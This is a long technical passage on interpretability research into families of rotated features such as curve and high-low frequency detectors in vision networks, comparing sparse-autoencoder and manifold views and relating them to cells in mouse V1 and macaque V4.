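Olah describes such a feature in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. He suggests continuity as a test of whether this description fits. For example, if a language model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that the days form one continuous feature. The corresponding test for curves is whether the network represents an intermediate angle as a point on the loop. Later in 2024,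 Gorton wrote that there was evidence that the curve features form a manifold.

Fel and colleagues studied this with a block-sparse featurizer, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but switches whole blocks of directions on and off instead of single directions. The size of a block's activity indicates how strongly a feature is present, and the activity's position within the block indicates which version of the feature it is. They allowed 16 dimensions per block. A single block responded to drawn curves at every angle and reconstructed the loop as one connected shape.

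To study the shape of this loop, they split it into harmonics:

$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{\omega} \left(u_\omega \cos\omega\theta + v_\omega \sin\omega\theta\right).$$

Here $m(\theta)$ is the block's contribution for a curve at angle $\theta$, $m_0$ is its average, and $u_\omega$ and $v_\omega$ are directions. The first harmonic completes one cycle as the curve makes a full turn, and the second completes two, so the second has the same value for an arch and a bowl. The first three harmonics accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variation.

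Another possible explanation for some units with two preferred angles is that they depend mainly on the second harmonic, which would give them two peaks 180 degrees apart. Fel and colleagues propose this explanation for units whose responses repeat every 180 degrees.

They also checked whether noise could have produced the higher harmonics. They gave the same block an artificial signal containing only the first harmonic and a matching amount of noise. The second and third harmonics then each accounted for only about 0.04 per cent of the variation, so noise can't explain the measured values.

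But ten separate detectors would also produce higher harmonics, because each has a narrow tuning curve. If each detector's response falls in a straight line from its peak to zero at 60 degrees on either side, the first three harmonics of the family's activity account for 55, 31 and 11 per cent of the variation, roughly similar to the measured values. The harmonics therefore show that the network represents angles in more detail than a plain circle would, but they are not evidence against a family of separate detectors.

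Fel and colleagues argue that the many curve features of a sparse autoencoder are an artefact of the method. If representing the loop accurately takes several directions at once, the sparsity penalty favours approximating each short stretch with a single direction, so the autoencoder divides the loop among many features. This argument is strong for autoencoder features but weaker for the ten units, which no autoencoder created. Each unit has its own ReLU, so the division into ten tuned detectors is part of the network. The block-sparse method is also biased, towards grouping directions into blocks.

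Describing a representation as separate features and describing it as a continuous curve can both be useful. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found ten features in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku that track how many characters the current line of text contains. Each feature responds to a limited range of counts, and the researchers compare them to curve detectors. The model's average activations for 150 different counts also lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation. Two or three neighbouring features are enough to reconstruct any point on that curve quite well. The researchers see the features as a good way to discover a representation, but find some of the model's calculations simpler to describe using the curve.

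### How many members a family has

A family of separate features has a definite number of members, and a good method should find all of them. If the family is instead a continuous loop, its members are samples from that loop, and their number depends partly on the method. Small experiments with known loops show how this happens.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points from a perfect circle. Autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features all divided the circle among them, so each found a "family" of a different size in the same data. More features reduced the loss slightly. A simple calculation shows why the gain is small. With $n$ evenly spaced directions of length 1, reconstructing a point halfway between two neighbours requires a total strength of

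$$\frac{1}{\cos(\pi/n)}.$$

The penalty is 1.41 for 4 features, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. It keeps falling as features are added, but only slightly after the first dozen or so.

Even small gains can matter if the loop occurs often. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common manifold took up so many of an autoencoder's 100 million features that the autoencoder discovered only 3 million distinct ones. A curve family could likewise absorb features that would otherwise represent something rarer, but Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in real networks. When the toy data also varied in distance from the centre, the autoencoders did not divide up the manifold in this way, and the benefit of extra features levelled off early. Curves in photographs also vary greatly in strength, so this version of the data may be closer to what InceptionV1 processes.

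An autoencoder can also represent a loop without dividing it into angles. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes:

- In compact capture, a small fixed group of features spans the whole loop, and their relative strengths give the position on it.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the loop, with almost no overlap.
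- In dilution, many features cover overlapping stretches, and some are redundant.

They tested this on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Compact capture worked best when the autoencoder could use about four features at a time. When the autoencoder could use more, it moved towards dilution. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, the autoencoders again showed dilution, and needed many more features to reconstruct a manifold than the manifold had dimensions.

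For a continuous family, the number of dimensions is therefore more meaningful than the number of features. Each harmonic needs up to two dimensions, one for the cosine and one for the sine. The first three harmonics of the curve block account for 89 per cent of its variation and fit into six dimensions. Ten units can represent six dimensions, so a gap between their preferred angles does not necessarily mean that the network lacks information about curves at the angles in between.

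The two views lead to different predictions:

| | Separate features | One continuous loop |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members | Fixed by the network | Depends on the method |
| Larger autoencoder | Finds no new angles once the list is complete | Can place new features between existing ones |
| Repeated training | Finds the same angles | May find different angles |
| Activations between two members | A mixture of two features | Another angle of the same feature |

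Gorton's gap-filling features could be the missing members of a fixed list, or new samples from a continuous loop that the ten units covered unevenly. Training autoencoders of several sizes, each with several random starts, would help distinguish these possibilities, but a stable number of features would not rule out a loop. For example, Michaud and colleagues saw the benefit of extra features level off on some continuous shapes, and Gurnee and colleagues found the same character-count features with dictionaries of different sizes.

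Changing the activations directly would be a stronger test. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activations for one character count with those for another, and the model changed where it broke the line. In InceptionV1, a researcher could move the mixed3b activations in small steps from the pattern for one curve detector's angle to the pattern for the next, following the path that a rotating curve produces. If the network uses a continuous loop, the mixed4a units that take input from the curve detectors should respond at each step much as they do to a real curve at the intermediate angle. The researcher should compare these responses with those along a straight path between the same two patterns, which would represent a mixture of two fixed features.

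## The same families in other networks and in animal vision

InceptionV1 is one network, trained on one collection of photographs. Its families could be a result of its design, of those photographs, or of luck. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues propose instead that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks, an idea they call universality. It combines three claims, which need different evidence:

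- Similar units form elsewhere. Feature visualizations, photographs and drawn shapes can show this.
- Similar families form elsewhere. To show this, someone has to test a whole group of units and find that they respond to the same thing at different angles and together cover the full range.
- Similar circuits build them. This requires the weights of the other network or, in an animal, the connections between its cells.

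### Curves and texture changes in other networks

Olah and colleagues report curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. They show examples from InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. These networks differ a lot in design. For example, VGG19 is an unbranched stack of layers with small filters, while ResNetV2-50 has shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers. The researchers also saw a few low-level features form repeatedly in simple convolutional networks they trained from scratch. They call all this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet put enough work into comparing networks.

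Earlier studies had found that different networks develop highly correlated units, but two units can be highly correlated without detecting the same feature. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 photographs show dogs and another 10 show other furry animals. If a dog detector in one network responds to those 100 and a fur detector in another responds to all 110, the correlation between them is about 0.95. Olah and colleagues therefore want researchers to characterise a feature first, then show that the same feature forms in many networks. For circuits, researchers would also have to find matching features in several successive layers and show that the weights between them have the same structure.

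High-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, come closer to this standard than curve detectors do. The table lists the results from *High-Low Frequency Detectors* for networks other than InceptionV1. A dash means the article gives no result.

| Network | Detectors | Directions covered | Separate weight groups for fine and coarse texture |
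|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | yes, at 29% of depth | full circle | yes |
| ResNetV2-50 | yes, at 29% of depth | full circle | yes |
| InceptionV4 | yes, at 33% of depth | full circle | — |
| InceptionV3 | yes | — | yes |
| AlexNet trained on Places | candidates | three directions | — |

In the first three networks, each detector is a single unit, not a combination of units that the researchers chose to imitate InceptionV1's detectors. The preferred angles differ slightly between networks, but each family covers all directions. Depth here means a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. InceptionV1's own detectors are in mixed3a, at a depth of 33 per cent. The agreement in depth is striking but partly lucky, because AlexNet has only eight main layers, so moving a detector by one layer would change its depth by more than ten percentage points.

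The table's last column covers circuits. Schubert and colleagues factorized the detectors' incoming weights in three other networks, as they had done for InceptionV1. In each network, one group's feature visualization showed fine texture and the other's showed coarse texture, and the two groups had nearly opposite spatial patterns. The textures suggest that these networks build the detectors the same way InceptionV1 does. The opposite patterns are weaker evidence, as they were for InceptionV1.

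The best circuit comparison for curves is the chain from lines to curves in a vision transformer. The order of assembly is the same, but the comparison does not test the tangent rule.

Most of these networks were trained on ImageNet, so they may resemble one another because they learned from the same photographs. This is especially a concern for high-low frequency detectors, because photographers often let the background blur behind a subject in focus. The AlexNet with candidate detectors was trained on a different collection, Places, but that also consists of photographs. Schubert and colleagues expect to find the detectors in networks trained on most practical datasets, though they accept that someone could construct an artificial dataset on which the detectors would not form. Training on rendered scenes in which everything is in focus would show how much the formation of these detectors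 depends on blur.

### Two-part cells in mouse visual cortex

Animals do not learn to see from ImageNet, so they provide a more independent comparison. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that discovering a feature in biology after predicting it from artificial networks would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

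Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found cells with a similar preference in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision. They were not looking for it. They wanted to know which changes to an image leave a cell's response strong, and designed a search that did not assume an answer:

1. They showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs while recording thousands of cells.
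2. They trained a small convolutional network to predict each cell's response to any image.
3. They used this network to compute the image that should excite a cell most, much as in feature visualization.
4. They computed 20 more images for the same cell, as different from one another as possible, each with a predicted response of at least 85 per cent of the maximum.
5. They showed the computed images to the same mice.

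The real cells responded to the varied images 75 per cent as strongly as to the most exciting image, which was fairly close to the prediction.

For many cells, the 20 images had the same two-part structure. One part of the receptive field always contained the same pattern in the same place, while the other contained a texture that could shift freely from image to image. To test this description, the researchers assembled new images from a fixed pattern and a shifting texture. These excited the cells 86 per cent as strongly as the original varied images, whereas images made only of shifting texture reached 31 per cent.

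The two parts also tended to differ in spatial frequency. In a random sample of 1,200 cells from six mice, about 77 per cent preferred finer detail in the shifting part than in the fixed part, and about 5 per cent preferred the opposite. The method does not seem to create this difference, because it hardly appeared in simulated simple cells, which respond to stripes in one position much like a Gabor filter, or in simulated complex cells, which also respond when the stripes shift.

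Ding and colleagues point out the parallel with high-low frequency detectors, but the match is only approximate. The detectors in InceptionV1 respond to many fine textures on one side and many coarse ones on the other. A mouse cell depends on a particular pattern on its coarse side, and replacing that pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced the response to 55 per cent. The fine side is less specific, since the response was still 74 per cent with textures taken from other cells.

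To test whether these cells prefer boundaries, the researchers used photographs in which people had outlined birds, and filled each bird and its background with stripes. For 99 per cent of the cells, the crop that excited the cell most contained a boundary between two kinds of stripes. The stripes on the two sides differed only in fineness for 39 per cent of cells, only in angle for 22 per cent, and in both for 38 per cent. Most of the simulated simple and complex cells preferred uniform stripes. The test used the predictive network instead of live mice, so its results depend on how well the network predicts responses to images quite unlike its training photographs.

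These results are good evidence for similar units, and they make it less likely that high-low frequency detectors exist only because of how people take photographs. They are less convincing as a successful prediction, because the filter-rectify-filter model of texture vision is older than the discovery of the detectors in InceptionV1. The mouse cells would form a similar family only if the lines that divide their receptive fields also covered all directions.

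Ding and colleagues also had some evidence about wiring, from a data set that combines recordings from a mouse with an electron-microscope map of the connections between its cells. They compared 706 connected pairs of cells in V1, with 19 different cells on the sending side, to pairs that were not connected even though their fibres ran close enough. The connected cells preferred more similar images than the unconnected ones did, which loosely resembles the positive weights between early and later curve detectors of the same orientation.

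The receiving cell also tended to tolerate more variation than the sending cell. On a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1, the average increase was 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for the comparison pairs. This small difference suggests that tolerance builds up from cell to cell, as between the Gabor filters and complex Gabor units of InceptionV1. The difference does not show whether the inputs of a two-part cell fall into a fine group and a coarse group with opposite spatial patterns, as expected from the circuit in InceptionV1.

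### Curvature cells in macaque area V4

Neuroscientists knew about cells that respond to curves long before researchers studied InceptionV1. Many of these cells are in V4, a stage between V1 and the inferotemporal cortex, where cells respond to objects. In *Shape Representation in Area V4*, Pasupathy and Connor (2001) studied 109 V4 cells using 366 closed shapes made by combining convex and concave pieces of boundary.

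Each cell responded to very different shapes, and none preferred a single type of whole shape. But *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation* describes how the shapes that excited a given cell usually had a similar piece of boundary in the same position. For example, a cell might respond to any shape with a sharp point on its left.

Two bell-shaped preferences describe such a cell. If a point on the boundary has curvature $c$ and lies in direction $a$ from the centre of the shape, its score is

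$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right).$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_a$ are the preferred curvature and direction, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_a$ set how quickly the response falls away from those values. Curvature is positive where the boundary bulges outwards and negative where it bends inwards. With a $\sigma_a$ of 23 degrees, a point with the preferred curvature but 46 degrees away from the preferred direction scores $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14.

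A curve detector in InceptionV1 has a slightly different preference from a V4 cell tuned to outward bulges at the top of a shape. An arch can be the top of a disc or the upper edge of a notch cut into the bottom of one. The line bends the same way in both cases, so a curve detector can respond to both, but the V4 cell should respond only to the disc's top.

Pospisil and colleagues tested AlexNet with 362 of these shapes. They fitted the formula to the responses of the network's 22,096 distinct units, leaving out those that responded to far fewer or far more shapes than V4 cells do. They calculated the correlation between each unit's responses and the fitted ones. Unit 113 of the second convolutional layer had a correlation of 0.78 and preferred a sharp point at the upper left. A V4 cell with a correlation of 0.76 preferred a sharp point on the left, so the two preferences differ mainly by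 a 45-degree rotation.

Across all units, the upper range of correlations was similar to that in V4. Two controls make this more convincing:

- In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14 per cent of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the upper range. The network's design therefore does not produce the match without training.
- When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99 per cent of units fell below 0.07. The formula is therefore not flexible enough to fit any set of responses.

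Once the researchers corrected for noise in the biological recordings, the typical V4 cell fitted better than the typical unit in any layer of AlexNet. That comparison favours V4, because Pasupathy and Connor had chosen cells that seemed sensitive to complex shapes in preliminary tests. The overlap between the best examples is therefore more informative than the difference between the averages.

V4 cells also tend to keep their shape preferences when the shapes move. One cell's responses to 56 shapes at the centre of its receptive field had a correlation of 0.97 with its responses to the same shapes a sixth of the field's width away. AlexNet's unit 113 continued to respond strongly when the shapes moved, but soon preferred different ones, so a unit that matches a V4 cell in one property may not match it in another. Units in the fourth convolutional layer kept their preferences over larger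 shifts than unit 113 did.

Two imaging studies suggest that V4 has something like families. *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4* (Tang, Song and colleagues, 2020) reported patches less than a millimetre wide whose cells preferred curved contours to straight ones. Within these patches, cells that preferred circles or particular curve orientations formed smaller clusters. *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2020) reported patches arranged in order from low to high curvature.

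Neighbouring cells within a cluster still varied considerably in Tang and colleagues' recordings. The grouping in InceptionV1 is loosely similar, with all ten curve detectors in one branch. In both cases, units that use the same inputs may be grouped together because this requires fewer connections, but neither imaging study tested that explanation.

### One response, several possible circuits

A V4 cell and a curve detector could respond similarly but depend on different circuits. One alternative to the circuit in InceptionV1 uses endstopped cells, which respond more strongly to a short line than to one that extends beyond a central region. *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations* proposes that the brain uses these cells to detect curvature.

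The toy curve detector from earlier makes the comparison concrete. Its line detectors output 1 for a line at their own angle and 0.5 for a line 30 degrees off. Suppose an endstopped cell has a weight of 2 from a level-line detector at its centre and −1 from a level-line detector at each end:

| Stimulus | Endstopped cell | Toy curve detector |
|---|---|---|
| Arch | 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 | 1.5 |
| Level line | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 | −0.5 |
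| Bowl | 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 | −2.5 |

Both circuits respond more to an arch than to a straight line. But the endstopped cell responds equally to a bowl, because it detects only that the line bends. A later stage has to compute the direction of the bend, whereas the toy curve detector gets it from lines at different angles in different places.

The researchers compared their endstopping model with the 75 of Pasupathy and Connor's 109 cells that had the clearest preferences, and found the responses compatible. Endstopping is therefore a possible explanation, but the comparison doesn't show that it is the right one. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* shows how weak such evidence can be by comparing two models of V4, HMAX and SparseShape. HMAX goes directly from cells for orientation to cells for shape. SparseShape adds a stage between them that represents which way a contour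 bends.

On the shapes used for training, the two models had almost the same median correlation with real cells, 0.72 for HMAX and 0.71 for SparseShape. On other shapes, SparseShape did slightly better, with 0.60 against 0.57. The models differ more clearly when the shapes are moved. HMAX cells respond regardless of where a shape lies in the receptive field, while V4 cells respond less as it moves away from the centre, even if they still prefer the same shapes.

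A proposal about human vision comes closer to the construction in InceptionV1. Kellman, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape*, suggest that people represent a contour as a series of arcs, each with constant curvature. To detect these arcs, their model uses "arclets", each made of three Gabor filters that lie along the same circle. Each filter is turned by the same angle relative to the one before. If neighbouring filters are a distance $s$ apart and the turning angle is $\alpha$, the radius of the circle is

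$$r = \frac{s}{2\sin(\alpha/2)}.$$

InceptionV1's curve detectors respond most strongly to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, which would need a turning angle of about 7.6 degrees at mixed3a's eight-pixel spacing. Doubling the spacing at the same angle doubles the radius, so a large shape and a small copy of it have the same turning angles at different scales. This may help people recognise a shape at any size. The model has six scales and thirteen turning angles (six in each direction and one for straight lines), for 78 combinations.

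Arclets and curve detectors both combine straight pieces along the tangent of a curve, but the constructions differ in several ways:

- An arclet combines Gabor filters directly. InceptionV1 first builds lines and small curves.
- The Gabor filters in an arclet respond to an edge with a particular side bright. Complex Gabor units in the second layer of InceptionV1 already ignore which side is bright.
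- Arclets compete to describe each stretch of a contour, so the best match wins. A curve detector in InceptionV1 relies on negative weights from curves that face the opposite way.

Kellman and colleagues tested the model on filled shapes against plain backgrounds, and its descriptions agreed well with human perception. This supports the idea that people describe contours with arcs, but perceptual data alone can't show which cells connect to which. The tests also left out textured photographs, which the handmade curve circuit had trouble with.

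*Curvature Sensitive Cells in the Modular Structure of the Visual Cortex* (Citti and Liontou, 2026) uses geometry to derive a similar order of assembly. In their theory, curvature cells receive input from Gabor-like orientation cells, and shifting, rotating and rescaling are the natural symmetries of the curvature family. The paper shows that this arrangement is mathematically coherent, but does not use new recordings to test whether the cortex has it.

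### Small models of single V4 cells

Another way to study a cell's circuit is to train a network to imitate the cell, then shrink the network until it is small enough to understand. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) at Carnegie Mellon, Princeton and Cold Spring Harbor did this for V4 in *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*. They recorded macaque cells in 44 sessions, with about 50 cells per session and about 78,000 different images in total.

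The researchers first trained a large model, with 60 million parameters, to predict the V4 responses from the activity of a middle layer of the image classifier ResNet50. They then used this model's predictions for 12 million photographs to train a much smaller network that took the images themselves as input. Training the small network directly on the recordings had failed because there was too little data. Finally, they deleted filters that contributed little, and stopped when the predictions became noticeably worse.

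The resulting compact models, one for each cell, had a median of 164 filters and about 5,000 times fewer parameters than the large model. They explained about 55 per cent of the variation in the cells' responses, compared with 60 per cent for the large model and 45 per cent for a simple readout of ResNet50. Cowley and colleagues also computed images that should strongly excite particular cells and showed them to the monkeys. The cells responded about 2.5 times as strongly to these images as to ordinary photographs.

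The first three layers of the compact models had similar filters from cell to cell. After the third layer, the number of filters dropped sharply and the models diverged. To test how much could be shared, the researchers trained one model with common filters in the first three layers and separate later layers for each cell. Ten filters per shared layer were enough to predict the responses better than the ResNet50 readout, and adding more than about 50 brought little further benefit. Random filters did worse, so training the shared filters helped. InceptionV1 also reuses its early units, with the same edge detectors contributing to line, curve and circle detectors.

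One compact model responded to small dots, with a circuit that resembles how InceptionV1 builds small circles from edges around a centre. Four filters in the third layer respond to the curved corners of a dot, and each passes its signal to a position shifted from the corner toward the centre. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each sends a 1 to a point four pixels closer to the centre, and the next unit has a bias of −3. For a dot with a radius of four pixels, all four signals meet at the centre and give 4 − 3 = 1. For a dot with a radius of twelve, they arrive at four separate points and each gives 1 − 3 = −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. Two more filters inhibit the response to long edges, which only large dots have.

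The researchers checked this account by switching filters off. Without one filter in the fourth layer, the model no longer distinguished dots by size. No single filter in the third layer was as important, and most of the preference for small dots remained with 40 of its 54 filters off. The preference therefore comes from combining about ten third-layer filters.

Cowley, Stan and colleagues report in the published version of *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026) that models of V1 and the inferotemporal cortex also compress well. According to ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work*, about five shared filters were enough for V1, ten for V4 and sixty for the inferotemporal cortex. Du's *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex* describes separate work on V1 in mice and monkeys, in which two convolutional layers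 were enough. The first layer needed only 16 filters, but the second had to be large. Models from both groups thus use small sets of early filters, although the exact number depends on how accurate the predictions have to be.

The compact models learned from a model that used ResNet50's features, so filters that resemble those of an image classifier are only weak evidence that the brain has them too. The compact models are also convolutional networks, and a cell could produce the same responses with different wiring. Cowley and colleagues therefore present the dot circuit as a hypothesis about V4. Researchers could test it by tracing which V1 and V2 cells connect to a real dot cell, then silencing those that prefer one corner of the dot to see whether the dot cell still distinguishes small dots from large ones.

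## What studying families adds to studying single units

Each of the compact V4 models explains a single cell. Researchers could study InceptionV1 the same way, one unit at a time, without using the fact that many units are rotated copies of one another. They would ask much the same questions, but a family gives them more ways to find the answers:

| Question | One unit | A family |
|---|---|---|
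| What does the unit detect? | Show it photographs and drawings | Also rotate the stimulus and see whether the expected neighbour takes over |
| How does the network build it? | Interpret its own weights | Interpret one pattern, then look for rotated copies in the other units |
| Is anything missing? | The unit gives no clue | An angle that no member covers suggests where to look |
| Does the network need it? | Remove the unit | Remove all the members, so that neighbours cannot fill in |

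### One pattern for many units

Olah and colleagues compare equivariance to finding the same inlined function throughout a computer program. An inlined function is code that the compiler copies in full wherever the program uses it. Someone reading the compiled program has to recognise the copies, but then needs to understand the function only once.

Convolution already makes vision networks easier to study because each unit of mixed3b applies one filter at 784 positions, so understanding that filter explains 784 detectors. Brains don't share filters across positions, so neuroscientists face tens of thousands of shifted copies of the same feature. Olah and colleagues hope that building in further symmetries could make early vision another ten times simpler to study.

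By one estimate, equivariance reduces how much a person has to understand about the circuit in *Curve Circuits* by a factor of about 50. The network still stores and uses every weight.

Symmetry among ten curve detectors can't by itself produce a 50-fold reduction in the number of distinct weights. Ten rotations make at most ten weights equal, so they reduce that number by at most a factor of ten, or twenty with mirror reflection. The rest of the reduction would have to come from elsewhere, such as larger families in earlier layers, or from leaving something out.

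One way of counting gives 50. If ten early curve detectors feed ten later ones, there are 100 small grids of weights between them. Rotation reduces these to ten different grids, one for each difference in angle, and reflection reduces the ten to six. A typical description of the circuit includes only two of the six, saying that early detectors excite later ones for curves in the same direction and inhibit those for curves in the opposite direction. Going from 100 grids to two is a 50-fold reduction, but the last step ignores the 80 grids that connect detectors at other angles.

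The estimate may not have come from this calculation, but the example shows two ways to shorten the description. Describing exact copies only once loses no information, but ignoring the less important weights might. The handmade network suggests that a short description is enough for drawn curves, though not for colour and texture.

### Predictions about units nobody has studied

The claim that a unit detects arches predicts only how that unit responds. If ten units form a rotated family, a researcher who has studied one member closely needs only another member's preferred angle to predict its tuning curve and the arrangement of its incoming weights. The rotated photographs in *Curve Detectors* confirmed the tuning predictions, because the units responded one after another in the expected order as the angle changed.

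Gaps in a family can also suggest missing features. In the 2020 talk, Olah asked whether there might be a "periodic table" of visual features. Chemists used gaps in the real periodic table to predict undiscovered elements. The nearest equivalents are the extra curve features that Gorton found in the gaps between the ten units.

The comparison with the periodic table slightly overstates how much families can predict. Chemists used the table to predict particular properties for each missing element, but no rule fixes how far apart curve detectors should be. Finding a hidden feature in a gap seems to support the family account, but finding only the overlap of two broad neighbours, or a double-curve unit, doesn't count against it. Predictions about rotated stimuli and weights are better tests because they can clearly fail for a particular unit.

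### A coincidence in one unit and in ten

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, warns that a researcher who looks for a plausible feature will often find evidence of it even when it isn't there. For example, networks trained on ImageNet contain dog-head detectors. The layer before these has separate detectors for snouts, eyes and fur, which together predict a dog's head very accurately. Someone who trains a simple classifier on that earlier layer will therefore wrongly conclude that it already contains a dog-head detector.

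Studying a family of units can help avoid mistaking a chance pattern in the weights for a meaningful one. Suppose a meaningless set of weights has a one in ten chance of looking like a path along a curve. One such unit is unremarkable, but the chance that ten independent sets of meaningless weights would all show the pattern, each rotated to its own angle, is one in ten billion.

The ten curve detectors are not independent, however. They learned from the same photographs, their inputs pass through the same bottleneck, and the same few people interpreted them. If something they share produces a misleading pattern, finding that pattern in all ten is hardly better than finding it in one. For example, combing appears in every curve detector, but this doesn't show whether it is useful or a side effect.

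Comparing units in a family helps rule out features that merely accompany the one a unit detects. Network Dissection labelled unit 372 "cat", although the unit appears to detect whiskers pointing to the left. If a second unit responded to whiskers pointing to the right, "cat" could not explain the difference between the two units, because cats have both kinds of whiskers. A researcher who studied only unit 372 could also discover the mistake by flipping the photographs, but would have less reason to try.

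### Are families real or only convenient?

People sorted the families by hand, so the groups might reflect human taste. Experiments can test whether certain units are rotated copies of each other, and there is strong support for this in curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. Where one family ends and another begins is much more a matter of choice.

Gorton's automatic clusters support the first claim more than the second. The group crosscoder was bound to group rotated copies together, because its similarity score ignores rotation and reflection. The clusters' broad agreement with the hand-made list is better evidence, since the score did not use that list. But the borders between families were much fuzzier with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and even the crosscoder put divots and corners in one cluster with no border between them. The method tested only rotations and reflections.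 Gorton suggests extending it to size and hue, which would test other families on the list.

Finding families by hand is also slow. Researchers spent months on ten curve detectors, which seems discouraging for a network with about 10,000 units. However, *Curve Detectors* reports that the researchers understood the basics at first glance, since feature visualizations and dataset examples for a unit take only seconds to look up. Many units can be understood this quickly, but first impressions can mislead, and feature visualization has the weaknesses described earlier.

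By Olah's 2020 tally, the group understood about 3,000 of 10,000 units, including about 80 per cent of those in early vision. Early vision covers the first five layers, which have 1,056 units, so about 845 of the understood units were there. In the later layers, the group understood about 2,150 of roughly 9,000 units, or 24 per cent. The group decided for itself what counted as understanding a unit. Olah described understanding the units as only the first of two steps, the second being to understand the weights.

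Another objection is that the symmetry is only approximate. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that one unit may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, which someone who studies only the shared pattern would miss. Suppose a researcher averages the corresponding weights of a family into a template $\hat W$ and measures how well it fits:

$$\text{fit} = 1 - \frac{\sum (W - \hat W)^2}{\sum W^2}.$$

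In the earlier example with four curves and sixteen weights, changing one weight from 2 to 1 halved one detector's response. But the average of the four corresponding weights fell only to 1.75, and the fit was still 0.96. A good overall fit can therefore hide a serious error in one member. The template is still useful because it shows where to look for exceptions, but someone has to check each unit.

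Rotated families also become less common in the middle layers, and mirrored pairs become more common. Studying a pair together saves at most half the work. It also protects less against coincidence. If each unit has the same one in ten chance as before of showing a misleading pattern, both would show it one time in a hundred.

Other families in later layers vary in less precise ways. Olah and colleagues mention human and dog versions of the same feature and, in a network trained on photographs of places, units for different camera perspectives. As with long and short snouts, there is no exact rule for matching the weights. These families may still help people find their way around the network, but they allow fewer strict tests.

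### Does the network need its single units?

All this work would matter less if the units themselves hardly mattered to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, raised this doubt by removing units and measuring how much worse the network became. They compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

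Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average output for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, removing more class-selective units tended to do less harm (correlation −0.43). In a network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that a network may not need such units to perform well.

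The experiments by Morcos and colleagues are weaker evidence against curve detectors than they seem. A curve detector can have low class selectivity because many kinds of object have curved edges. If its average output were 12 for clocks and 10 for everything else, its class selectivity would be only 0.09. The experiments give no reason to think that units with low class selectivity are unimportant. Morcos and colleagues say their results may extend to selectivity for features, but that they did not test this.

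In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how removing a single unit affected accuracy on each class. They used a version of AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. A 50-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the overall average by only about 0.14 points, so overall accuracy is a poor way to detect it.

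For more than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some classes will do badly by chance. But the classes with the largest drops usually match what the unit detects, which chance would not explain. The waterfall unit, for instance, also matters for fountains and hot springs.

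Removal can also make a unit look less important than it is. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that if several units carry the same information, the network can lose any one of them without much harm. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes conflicting results from removal experiments, including one study in which selectivity seemed mildly beneficial once the researchers removed several units together. The method of removal also affects the results. Morcos and colleagues did more damage by fixing a unit's output at its average than by fixing it at zero.

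Redundancy is a particular problem within families, because neighbouring members respond to some of the same stimuli. After one curve detector is removed, its two neighbours still respond weakly to its curves, and double-curve units may also help detect them. Removing all ten curve detectors would be a fairer test of whether the network needs them, with ten other units from the same branch removed as a comparison. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

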